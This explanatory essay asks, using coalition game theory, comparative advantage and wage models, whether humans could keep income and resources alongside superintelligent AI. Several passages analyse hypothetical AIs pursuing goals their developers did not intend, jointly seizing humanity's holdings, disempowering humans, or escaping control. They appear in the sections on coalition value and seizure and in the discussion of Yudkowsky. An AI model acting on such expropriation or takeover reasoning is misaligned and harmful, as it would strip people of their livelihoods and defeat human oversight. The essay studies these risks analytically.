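# Whether humans can stay in coalitions with advanced AI: economic models of competition and cooperation

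## What would it mean for humans to keep a share in a coalition with AI?

In economics, a coalition is a group of agents who act together and divide what they produce. Households, firms, trade blocs and states are all coalitions in this sense. Until recently, every member of a coalition was a person or an organisation that people ran. AI systems may change that, since they already do work that only people used to do. Labour economists, game theorists, legal scholars and AI risk researchers now study whether humans could stay in coalitions with far more capable systems.

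The hard case is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task, including strategy and persuasion. A weaker system still needs people to supply something, and somebody has to pay them for it, but a superintelligence might need nothing from them. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that we can treat such a system as a party to a deal, whatever its inner life, if it acts as if it pursued goals and those goals can differ from the ones its developers intended. If AI stays a tool with no goals of its own, the same problem arises between the people who control it and everyone else.

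Some economists expect trade or law to keep humans in the coalition. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith grants that AI may eventually outperform people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work. His argument works only if the amount of AI is limited by something people don't also need, such as computing power, rather than by energy or land. Smith concedes that if more energy were all it took to make more AI, it might be profitable to starve people to get it, so he favours laws that stop data centres from using up what humans need to live.

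In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans should rely on law more than on shared values. He compares humans in an age of vastly superior machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they care much more about whether the locals respect their property than about what else the locals value. Legal scholars have since asked whether existing law could protect humans in this way, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) think it could not. They model humans and AIs under today's rules as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and go to court, as corporations do.

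Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. One reason is that humans cannot reason reliably about such systems' code.

Smith and Yudkowsky could both be right about the cases they have in mind. Smith assumes that humans own the AI and collect its profits, and worries that they could lose that ownership. Yudkowsky does not make that assumption. Much of their dispute is about which rules would still hold once one side had the power to break them.

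### Share and level

"Keeping a share" can mean keeping a fraction of total output or resources (the share) or keeping an absolute amount (the level). If total output grows from 100 to 1,000 while human income grows from 60 to 90, the human level rises by half but the human share falls from 60% to 9%.

Smith's hopes are mostly about the absolute level of people's income. Smith says that in a society with a real income of $10 million per head, rich people would not think twice about paying $300 for a haircut. Smith also describes a less comfortable version, in which doctors and hairdressers get a 10% raise while a handful of people who own the AI infrastructure become quadrillionaires. Everyone would be better off in absolute terms, but nearly everyone would have a smaller share of the total.

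Whether people can feed themselves depends on how much they have in absolute terms, but their share of the total still matters when they have to outbid others for something in fixed supply, such as land. A group with 1% of all spending power cannot expect to win much land at auction from rivals who want it badly. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy that a person needs, but as Mohseni notes, only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can find a use for any amount.

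### Four things a human share could rest on

Work is the most familiar basis for a human share. As long as AI systems depend on human labour, or on institutions and supply chains that people run, humans must receive enough to keep those going.

Property is another way to keep a share. People who own land, company shares or the machines can live on the income without working, as Hanson's retirees do. The danger is expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent or compensation. Property rights protect owners from this only as far as they are enforced.

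Humans might also keep a share because they can do damage. They could cut off electricity, sabotage equipment or fight, and an AI that expected this might prefer to give them a share. Each party's disagreement point is what it would be left with if bargaining failed, after any losses from conflict. Anything that worsens one side's disagreement point strengthens the other side's bargaining position. Mohseni measures the damage humans can do relative to what the AI can produce, so the same amount of damage gives humans less leverage as the AI grows more productive.

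The remaining basis for a human share is the AI's care for humans. Alignment is how closely an AI's goals match human interests, and an aligned AI would leave resources to humans because it gives weight to their welfare, even if they had nothing to offer in return. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks only this kind of care will be enough. Hinton compares it to a mother's care for her baby and expects any AI without it to replace humanity.

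Law is not on this list because it needs an enforcer. If humans enforce it, law is one form of their power to impose costs. If AIs enforce it, Mohseni argues, the outcome depends on what those AIs care about. Hanson would answer that machines need law among themselves and may keep it for that reason, regardless of what they think of people.

### The value of a coalition and the core

Cooperative game theory takes as given what each group of players can achieve together and studies how the members will divide it. It assigns every possible group S a number v(S), the total its members could obtain together without anyone outside the group. The simplest version, which is enough here, also assumes that players can transfer value to each other one for one, as they could with money.

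The core is the set of divisions that no group of members could improve on by leaving and acting alone. A division is in the core if the payments add up to what everyone produces together and the members of every group S receive, between them, at least v(S). According to *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), Francis Edgeworth proposed the idea in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies rediscovered it for game theory in the 1950s.

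The core is also closely tied to markets. Serrano describes a 1963 theorem by Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf, which shows that every outcome of a competitive market lies in the core and that, as the number of traders grows, the core shrinks until only market outcomes remain. Anyone who expects the market to keep humans in the coalition is therefore also claiming that humans receive something in a core outcome.

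Take two AIs, A and B, and treat humanity, H, as a single player. Suppose that each group could produce the following:

- v(A) = v(B) = 40 and v(H) = 10
- v(AB) = 100
- v(AH) = v(BH) = 52
- v(ABH) = 112

The two AIs make 20 more together than they would apart. Cooperating with humanity adds much less. One AI and humanity make 52 together, compared with 50 apart. Adding humanity to the pair of AIs raises the total from 100 to 112, which is only 2 more than the AIs and humanity would make separately, since humans could make 10 on their own.

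Humans receive between 10 and 12 of the total of 112, or roughly a tenth. They will not accept less than 10, because they can have that alone. The two AIs will not accept less than 100 between them, because they can have that without humans, which leaves at most 12 for humans. The other conditions do not narrow this range, because they all hold if each AI gets 51 and humans get 10, and also if each AI gets 50 and humans get 12.

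In this example, humans neither gain nor lose in absolute terms if the AIs become much more productive together. Suppose v(AB) rises to 1,000 and v(ABH) to 1,012, and everything else stays the same. The floor for humans is still 10, and the ceiling is still 12 (1,012 − 1,000), although their share of the total has fallen to about 1%. The range is also 10 to 12 if v(AB) rises to a million and v(ABH) stays 12 above it.

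That result assumes that what humans add stays fixed. If AI made human land and labour more productive, v(H) and the range would both rise. If the AIs learned to do the small extra thing that humans do for them, the ceiling would drop from 12 to 10, and humans would get only what they already had.

### When the AIs can take what humans hold

The humans' share has depended mostly on the 10 they can fall back on, and so far nothing has threatened that 10. Serrano explicitly states the underlying assumption that players outside a group cannot prevent it from achieving its value. That is a lot to assume when one party is much stronger than the other.

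Suppose the two AIs can seize the humans' 10 if they act together, but not alone, and that they lose 3 in the fight. Without an agreement with humans, the pair can get 100 + 10 − 3 = 107, so v(AB) = 107, and humans are left with nothing, so v(H) = 0. The total for all three is still 112, because a peaceful deal wastes nothing on fighting. The floor for humans is 0 and the ceiling is 112 − 107 = 5.

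| Case | v(H) | v(AB) | v(ABH) | Humans receive | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 100 | 112 | 10 to 12 | 8.9% to 10.7% |
| AIs far more productive together | 10 | 1,000 | 1,012 | 10 to 12 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| AIs can seize the 10 at a cost of 3 | 0 | 107 | 112 | 0 to 5 | 0% to 4.5% |

In that last row, the threat of seizure alone moves the range, and every division in it leaves humans with less than the 10 they could have made in a world without AIs. They would still accept, because refusing could leave them with nothing. Mohseni uses this gap between the disagreement point and the no-interaction baseline (what each party would have if the other did not exist) to argue that both sides can peacefully accept a bargain that leaves the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

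The ceiling of 5 is the 2 that humans add through cooperation plus the 3 that the AIs save by not having to fight. If the AIs would lose 6 through seizure, the ceiling would be 8. Humans could hope to get their original 10 back only if the AIs would lose at least 8. If humans had nothing to add, the ceiling would equal the AIs' losses from seizure. Mohseni's condition for an AI that does not care about humans is similar. The AI's dependence on humans and the losses they can impose on it must together exceed what humans need to be as well off as before.

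A human share therefore depends on what humans add, what they would hold outside the coalition, and whether the AIs could take it. The AIs' raw productivity matters much less. With v(AB) at 1,007 and v(ABH) at 1,012, the human share still ranges from 0 to 5. Greater AI capability reduces that share indirectly, by making humans less useful or seizure easier.

Expropriation can be efficient, so efficiency alone would not protect humans' share. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces ownership in the standard model of an exchange economy with a ranking by strength, in which any agent can take whatever a weaker one holds. Stronger agents choose before weaker ones, and under standard assumptions the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The model leaves out any losses from using force and limits how much each agent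 can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein note that without this limit, the strongest agent would get everything.

Care is the only basis without its own number in the example, because v(S) measures what a group could get, not what its members would choose to do. Care can still change the result. Suppose A cares enough about human welfare to refuse to join the seizure. B cannot carry it out alone, so humans keep their 10, and the range returns to 10 to 12. If the numbers let B act alone, A's good will would protect humans much less.

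### What the core leaves out

The core gives a range of stable divisions but doesn't select one. In the seizure case, an outcome where humans get 0 is as stable as one where they get 5, though the first leaves them destitute and the second leaves them with half of what they had before. Selecting a division within the range requires a theory of bargaining, such as John Nash's, which is based on each side's gain over its disagreement point.

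Competition can sometimes determine the humans' share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a classic case in which two people each hold a left glove, a third holds a right glove, and only a matched pair is worth anything. The core is a single division that gives the right glove's owner the whole value, since the other two can only undercut each other. Similarly, if A and B gain nothing from working together and only one of them can use human help at a time, then v(AB) = 80 and v(ABH) = 92. The only division in the core gives humans 12, the most they could get, because the AIs would bid against each other if humans were getting any less. Competition would instead work against humans if they split into rival groups that offer the same thing, and treating humanity as one player hides that risk.

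The theory also takes the coalitions as given. In the seizure case, v(H) was 0 only because A and B had joined forces. If they had stayed apart, it would have been 10, so v(H) has no single value. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) studies games in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one without losing anything, and finds that they have no fixed table of values because power depends on how the players group themselves. Humans could be on the winning side, for example by joining A against B.

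The core can be empty. Suppose any two of three players can take the whole of a prize worth 1. For a division to be in the core, each pair must receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5, which is more than the prize. As Garrido-Merchán explains, no division in such a game is safe from renegotiation. Humans might do well for a while in such a world, but they could not count on it lasting.

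Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding, but humans and an AI whose strength is growing may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Suppose the AIs agree today to leave humans 5. A year later, they would lose only 1 by seizure instead of 3, and the most that humans can insist on is 3. Humans who foresee this may prefer to halt the AIs' development while they still can. In Mohseni's model, they sometimes do so even when both sides would have been better off with a binding promise.

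## Does comparative advantage guarantee humans a living?

In the coalition example, cooperating with humans raised the total by 2. The standard economic explanation for such gains is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than any other producer would. The explanation works even if AI is better than people at everything.

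Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a human can make 1 design or 1 meal. Customers want both. When the AI cooks a meal, it gives up the 10 designs it could have made in that time, while a human who cooks a meal gives up only 1. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in cooking, despite being a hundred times slower at it.

If the human trades a meal to the AI for 5 designs, the human ends the hour with 5 designs instead of 1. The AI gives up 5 designs for the meal instead of the 10 it would have given up to make the meal itself. Both gain at any exchange rate between 1 and 10 designs per meal, and their gains always add up to 9 designs.

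One side can become better at everything without taking away the other's comparative advantage. In an example from *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026), Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, and Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas. Adam gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, and Betty gives up only 2, so Betty should grow the bananas. If a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive at both, he can grow more of either than Betty can, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana. Likewise, an AI that could make 10,000 designs or 1,000 meals an hour would still give up 10 designs for each meal.

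### Why the argument needs AI to be scarce

In a March 2024 post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith borrows a textbook example about a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals, which are worth far more. The hire makes sense because there is only one of him. Smith thinks computing power limits AI in the same way. However quickly companies build chips, only so much computing power exists at any moment, and human brains don't use any of it.

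The example on Noahpinion is a doctor's appointment. An hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. But the computing power the AI doctor needs could do $2,000 of electrical engineering instead, so using it on the patient would waste $1,000. It makes more sense for the human to see the patient, even though an hour with the AI is worth five times as much.

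The same logic can make human work well paid. Suppose designs sell for $2 and meals for $20, so that an AI earns $2,000 an hour at either and a human cook earns up to $20. If the AI then becomes ten times better at design but no better at cooking, and designs keep their price, it can earn $20,000 an hour designing. A meal cooked by AI would then cost $200 in lost design income, and a human could charge nearly as much if customers still wanted meals at that price.

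Many readers thought Smith meant that people will always have good jobs. When he reposted the essay in March 2026, he explained on Noahpinion that he had only said this was possible, and that limits on computing power or data centres were one way it could happen.

Hendrickson gives a general rule for whether people or AI will do a task. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *c* the price of an hour of AI time. For a task *j*, let *L(j)* be a worker's hourly output and *A(j)* the AI's. Employers will use people if *w/L(j)* < *c/A(j)*, because each unit then costs less when a person makes it. The most a person can earn per hour at task *j* is therefore *c* × *L(j)/A(j)*, which is the price of an hour of AI time divided by the ratio of the AI's output to the worker's.

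As AI improves, Hendrickson expects demand for computing power to rise and demand for labour to fall. Wages would then fall relative to the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. He argues that running more AI agents would not change this, because they also need computing power and would push its price up further. He is right that people would keep a comparative advantage in something, but they could do so at any wage above zero.

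### How the wage can fall below the cost of living

With designs at $2 and meals at $20, as before, a human cook earns up to $20 an hour, ignoring the cost of ingredients. The cook's upkeep for each hour worked is half a meal ($10) plus $4 for housing and energy. That totals $14, which leaves up to $6.

Now suppose that companies can supply another hour of AI time for $100, counting chips, buildings and electricity, and customers are paying $2,000 for it. Companies will build more AIs until competition has pushed the price down to about $100. Machines can then supply designs for 10 cents and meals for $1, so nobody will pay a human cook more than $1 a meal.

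| | AI scarce | AI plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of AI time | $2,000 | $100 |
| Price of a design | $2 | $0.10 |
| Price of a meal | $20 | $1 |
| Most a cook can earn in an hour | $20 | $1 |
| Cook's upkeep per hour worked | $14 | $4.50 |

The human's comparative advantage in cooking hasn't changed. The AI still gives up 10 designs to make a meal, while the human gives up 1, and the human still earns ten times as much from cooking as from designing. But the human now earns $1 from cooking and needs $4.50.

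Cheaper food helps the cook, whose half a meal now costs 50 cents instead of $10. An hour of cooking will buy one meal however good the AI gets. But the cook can't make housing or energy, and an hour's work, which used to pay for five hours of both, now pays for a quarter of an hour.

Ricardo's theorem is consistent with all of this because it compares trading with not trading. The cook is better off selling meals, since without trade there would be no money for housing at all, but the income may still be too low to live on.

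Wages won't necessarily fall this far. Trammell notes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that in the simplest models of machines that can do everything we can, wages rise even as workers' share of income shrinks. The cook's wage fell below upkeep because housing and energy stayed at $4 while the price of cooking collapsed.

Ricardo himself came to worry about machinery. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), he announced in 1821 that his opinion of it had changed considerably. He wrote in a private letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all of its work. As a member of a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, he had seen what power looms were doing in the cotton industry.

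A May 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, also uses weaving as its example. A master weaver in Lancashire left bobbin winding to an apprentice, even though the master could wind faster, because the master's time was worth more at the loom. This arrangement suited the apprentice while master weavers were scarce. Power looms competed differently because factories could keep adding them.

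The Econlib article accepts that wages fall with the price of computing but argues that physical limits will keep computing scarce. The cost of running a system at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The article estimates that chips could become only about 140 times denser before their parts were as narrow as a carbon atom. But that estimate compares lengths, and shrinking every length 140-fold would fit almost 20,000 times as many transistors into the same area. Companies can also build more chips and write more efficient software. Land and electricity look like firmer limits on computing, but people need them too.

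### When the land is worth more than the worker

If a data centre would pay $4 for the land and energy that the cook uses in an hour, and the cook can pay only $1, the landlord will prefer the data centre. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to relying on Ricardo in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and works through an example in which two countries both save time by trading hot dogs for buns. He objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. It doesn't show that workers produce more than someone else could with the land, energy or sunlight that keeps them alive.

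Yudkowsky was answering people who think that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

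Trade alone doesn't guarantee humans a living. You couldn't sell Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77 if he could buy one for less elsewhere, even if eating it were worth $77 to him. To keep Earth's sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

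Keeping everyone alive would not take much energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the total for humanity at 800 gigawatts. That figure counts only the energy in food, and crops capture perhaps 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so the real requirement is larger. It is still a small fraction of the light that reaches Earth, but needing so little only helps humans if somebody is willing to provide it.

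The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want nearly all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this. The quick one is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. His deeper reason is that training AI to solve harder and harder problems tends to make it more relentless. An economist could doubt both reasons and still accept what he says about Ricardo.

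The argument also changes if people own the land. The cook could then rent it to the data centre for $4 and stop cooking, as long as the data centre's owners couldn't take it without paying. But the cook would then be living on income from property, which has little to do with comparative advantage.

### What happened to the horses

Something similar has already happened to working animals. The number of horses and mules on US farms fell by 87%, from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture). Over much of the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million, according to official figures reported by the farming news outlet Southeast AgNet (2026).

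England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who explains that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Horses had benefited from earlier machines. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a horse towing a barge on a canal could pull about 50 times as much as on a road. Cheaper transport brought so much more traffic that overall demand for horses held steady or grew, although some people had expected canals to put them out of work. Railways did put many long-distance coaches out of business. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations,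 and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

For about 150 years, anyone who predicted the end of the working horse would have been wrong. Then motor vehicles and tractors improved until they could do almost everything horses did.

The essay's example of a horse and a tractor works like the cook's. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If keeping the horse costs more than the profit on those 10 ton-miles, the farmer is better off without it. The price of hay halved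 between 1910 and 1930, but that wasn't enough to save the horses, perhaps because stabling and the farmer's time cost as much as ever.

Horses kept a comparative advantage in some work even as tractors replaced them. Csorba found them mostly on small farms, such as ones with a few acres of cotton or tobacco, where a tractor didn't pay for itself. But about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

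AI may leave small jobs to people for the same reason. Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, model the fixed cost of training or adapting a system for each task. That cost is worth paying only if there is enough of the task to do. Even so, they project that automation by computer vision will reach firms with 60% of US employment by 2035.

Economists often argue that displaced workers will find new jobs because machines make goods cheaper, so customers have more to spend on other things. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the same reasoning, applied to horses a century ago, would have wrongly implied that they could always earn their feed.

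Unlike horses, people can learn to use new machines and invent new jobs for themselves, and the evidence so far suggests they are doing so with AI. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, reports that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age was close to its all-time high in September 2026. Software developers' share of employment was rising even though AI was writing more and more of their code, because they had new work deciding what the AI should build and checking the results. But horses were also doing well in 1900, and these figures show only that people can adapt to AI that still needs help. They are weak evidence about what would happen with AI that learns each new job as quickly as people invent it.

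People also make choices that horses could not. Owners decided how many horses to breed, and much of the fall in numbers presumably came from farmers not replacing animals that died. In 1940, slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, although by 1956 they took almost half. People decide for themselves how many children to have, and they can vote for limits on data centres. They can also turn down a job that pays too little, but only if they have something else to live on.

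Ownership may be the biggest difference between people and the horses that tractors replaced. People own the AI companies, and the owners can live on the profits and spend some of them on human cooks. A cook who owns nothing still depends on whether the owners want a meal cooked by a person.

The number of horses in the United States and Canada eventually rose again, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond*. People now keep them more for company and recreation than for work. Horses recovered because people like them, so their recovery fits the hope that AI will care about us better than it fits Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage.

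### Slow and unreliable partners

Ricardo's example leaves out transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing a deal. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a critique of Smith's post, argues that AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person.

In the cook example, the AI needs 36 seconds to cook a meal itself. To get the meal from the cook, it must give at least 1 design in exchange, which takes it 3.6 seconds to make. If briefing the cook and checking the meal take the AI more than the remaining 32.4 seconds, no trade can benefit both sides. If the AI were ten times faster at everything, the limit would drop to 3.24 seconds. Being better at everything can therefore end the trade when dealing with people takes time, though it made no difference when dealing with them took none.

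An AI could leave the supervision to a cheaper system, or do other work while the cook reads the instructions. The cook's mistakes are harder to avoid. Suppose the ingredients for a meal are worth 30 designs, and the human ruins one meal in three while the AI ruins none. On average, each attempt by the human wastes ingredients worth 10 designs, more than the 9 designs the trade could have gained.

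Another objection in the critique is that people probably wouldn't choose a human surgeon over an AI with a higher success rate. Smith could answer that the human will be cheaper, which may be enough for many services. But a lower price may not be enough if the AI's service is of higher quality. In his example, an appointment is worth $1,000 with the AI and $200 with the human doctor. If the difference is one of quality, no number of visits to the human adds up to one with the AI. If the computing power costs $2,000, the patient sees the human. If it costs $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human doctor can charge at most $100. If it costs less than $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the human worked for free. Unlike in Ricardo's example, there is then no positive wage at which the human can find work.

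### When work would pay for a living

People can live on their work if there is enough of some task for which the price of AI time, divided by how many times more productive the AI is at that task, covers their upkeep and transaction costs. Without transaction costs, the cook breaks even when meals sell for $8, because upkeep is then $4 for half a meal plus $4 for housing and energy. If an AI cooks 100 meals an hour, its time must cost at least $800 an hour for the cook to break even.

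Smith's limits could help in two ways. A cap on computing power would keep AI time expensive, which would support the cook's wage. Reserving land and energy for people would instead lower the cook's living costs. If housing and energy cost 50 cents per hour worked, the cook could get by on $1 meals without any cap on computing. Restricting the land and energy that data centres can use would partly support the wage and partly lower living costs.

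A cap on computing might have to tighten as AI improves. If an hour of AI time costs $800 and an AI can cook 1,000 meals in that hour, each meal costs 80 cents. The cook keeps the old wage only if demand raises the price of AI time as fast as the AI's cooking improves. People do best when AI improves mostly at things they don't do for a living.

New kinds of work could help even if AI time stays cheap. If AI time costs $100 an hour, a person could earn up to $10 an hour at a task where AI is only ten times as productive, more than twice what the cook needs. Hendrickson expects cheap labour to encourage people to look for tasks that suit it. He also admits that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone ends up at subsistence.

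The argument fails if companies can keep building AI cheaply, AI has a large lead at everything customers will pay for, and machines compete with people for land and energy. Smith expects most governments to step in before AI prices people out of the energy they need. As noted in the critique of his post, he is then relying on a prediction about politics rather than on comparative advantage. Without such protection, people might still find jobs, but they would need other income to survive.

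## What could people live on if machines did all the work?

People who can't live on their work need income from property or from the state. Workers in the United States now receive about 60% of national income, a fraction that economists call the labour share. The owners of land, buildings, machines and companies receive the rest. If property is safe from both AIs and other people, wages could shrink to a tiny fraction of national income and still be enough to live on.

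### What could happen by 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities. They work on economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (GDP), compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
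| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income from work, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among office workers and professionals | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls about as much in four years as the US share did in the four decades after 1980, when it fell by slightly more than four points. In the extreme scenario it falls by 15 points, to 45%. Yet workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, because 45% of an economy that is a third larger is about 60% of the original. Tabarrok (2026) makes this his central point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*.

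Within that total, a large share of income shifts from some workers to others. In the extreme scenario, office workers and professionals together earn 31% less than they would have without AI. Wages in other occupations, such as building and electrical work, are about a third higher, because AI does none of that work and demand for it rises as the economy grows richer.

To get these results, Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 AI performs 30% of the economy's work, measured by what employers used to pay for it. AI more than doubles productivity on that work, does 90% of it without a human partner, and creates no new tasks for people. They assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They also leave out recessions, politics and catastrophes, and they assume how AI improves instead of deriving it from AI's contribution to research.

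The result also depends on a less obvious assumption about how quickly the economy can add machines. In the main version, the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is about 10% higher than it would have been without AI. If the stock grows by only 1%, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI, because machines stay scarce and their owners collect more of the gain. If companies could add any number of machines at the old rental price, the average wage would be 30% higher.

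### When a computer could replace anyone

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead, to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any useful work, including physical work, since computers can control machines. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. To keep growing, an economy needs ever more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, but not more "supplementary" work, which he suggests could include crafts and hospitality. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage in it, because relying on a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay with people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

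A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing power that the work saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is *A* × (*Q* + *H*). *Q* is the computing power of all the machines, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Wages add up to *A* × *H*, so the labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

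Suppose *A* is 1 and *H* is 100. When *Q* is 100, workers receive 100 out of 200, or half. When *Q* reaches 9,900, they still receive 100, but out of 10,000, so the labour share is 1%. The share falls even though nobody's pay has been cut, because machines have added output that people had no part in making.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion brains would perform fewer than 10²⁸, even at 10¹⁸ each, so the labour share would be practically zero.

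Supplementary work doesn't solve the problem, because the price of AI time limits what people can earn from such work, just as it limited the cook's wage. People would keep these jobs only because their labor was cheap.

How workers get to this point depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects gradual change, with people moving from easily automated tasks to harder ones. If computing power is plentiful but the necessary software doesn't exist yet, a worker's pay can rise for years because no machine can do the last part of the job, then drop suddenly when a program can do it.

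### Why wages might fall as well

Restrepo argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would work and earn as people did before. But if markets are competitive and the economy is already making the most of its resources, the move can't raise total output, so the workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

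In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages can collapse. They rank tasks by how hard each is to automate, then simulate four ways automation could progress through the ranking.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows 2% a year |
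| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the hard ones slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery per worker, and each unit does as much of an automated task as one worker could. People therefore make up 18% of the combined workforce, and they are scarce as long as more than 18% of tasks need a person. If automation pushes the share of tasks that need a person below 18% before anyone builds more machines, some people have to take work that a machine could do, and competition pulls everyone's pay down to what a unit of machinery earns.

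Building more machines delays this. With 9 units of machinery per worker, people would be 10% of the workforce and would stay scarce until fewer than 10% of tasks needed them. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their bout-of-automation scenario, capital accumulation falls behind and then catches up. Once machines can do every task, adding capital can't make people scarce again.

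Their numbers imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. Restrepo's no-AI zone doesn't prevent this fall because its workers would need machines. At the start, one worker with 4.6 machines makes about 2.1 units. After full automation, the same machines can make 2.3 units alone, so their owner would lose by lending them to the zone on the old terms.

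Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He says wages plus the income from those resources would still rise, but this would help only people who own some of them. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, income rises from 2.1 to 2.8 units for a household that supplies one worker and owns 4.6 machines, but falls from 1.4 to 0.5 for a worker who owns no machines.

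Resources in fixed supply are a bigger threat to wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals or land earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. The fixed supply limits growth and investors stop adding machines, so automation outpaces investment. In earlier work described in a Darden School of Business article, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered an even worse outcome, in which superintelligent machines would control more and more of the scarce resources until most people fell below subsistence.

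### Work that people want from people

Most of these results assume that customers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if an AI knew you perfectly, never tired and matched a team of the world's best therapists.

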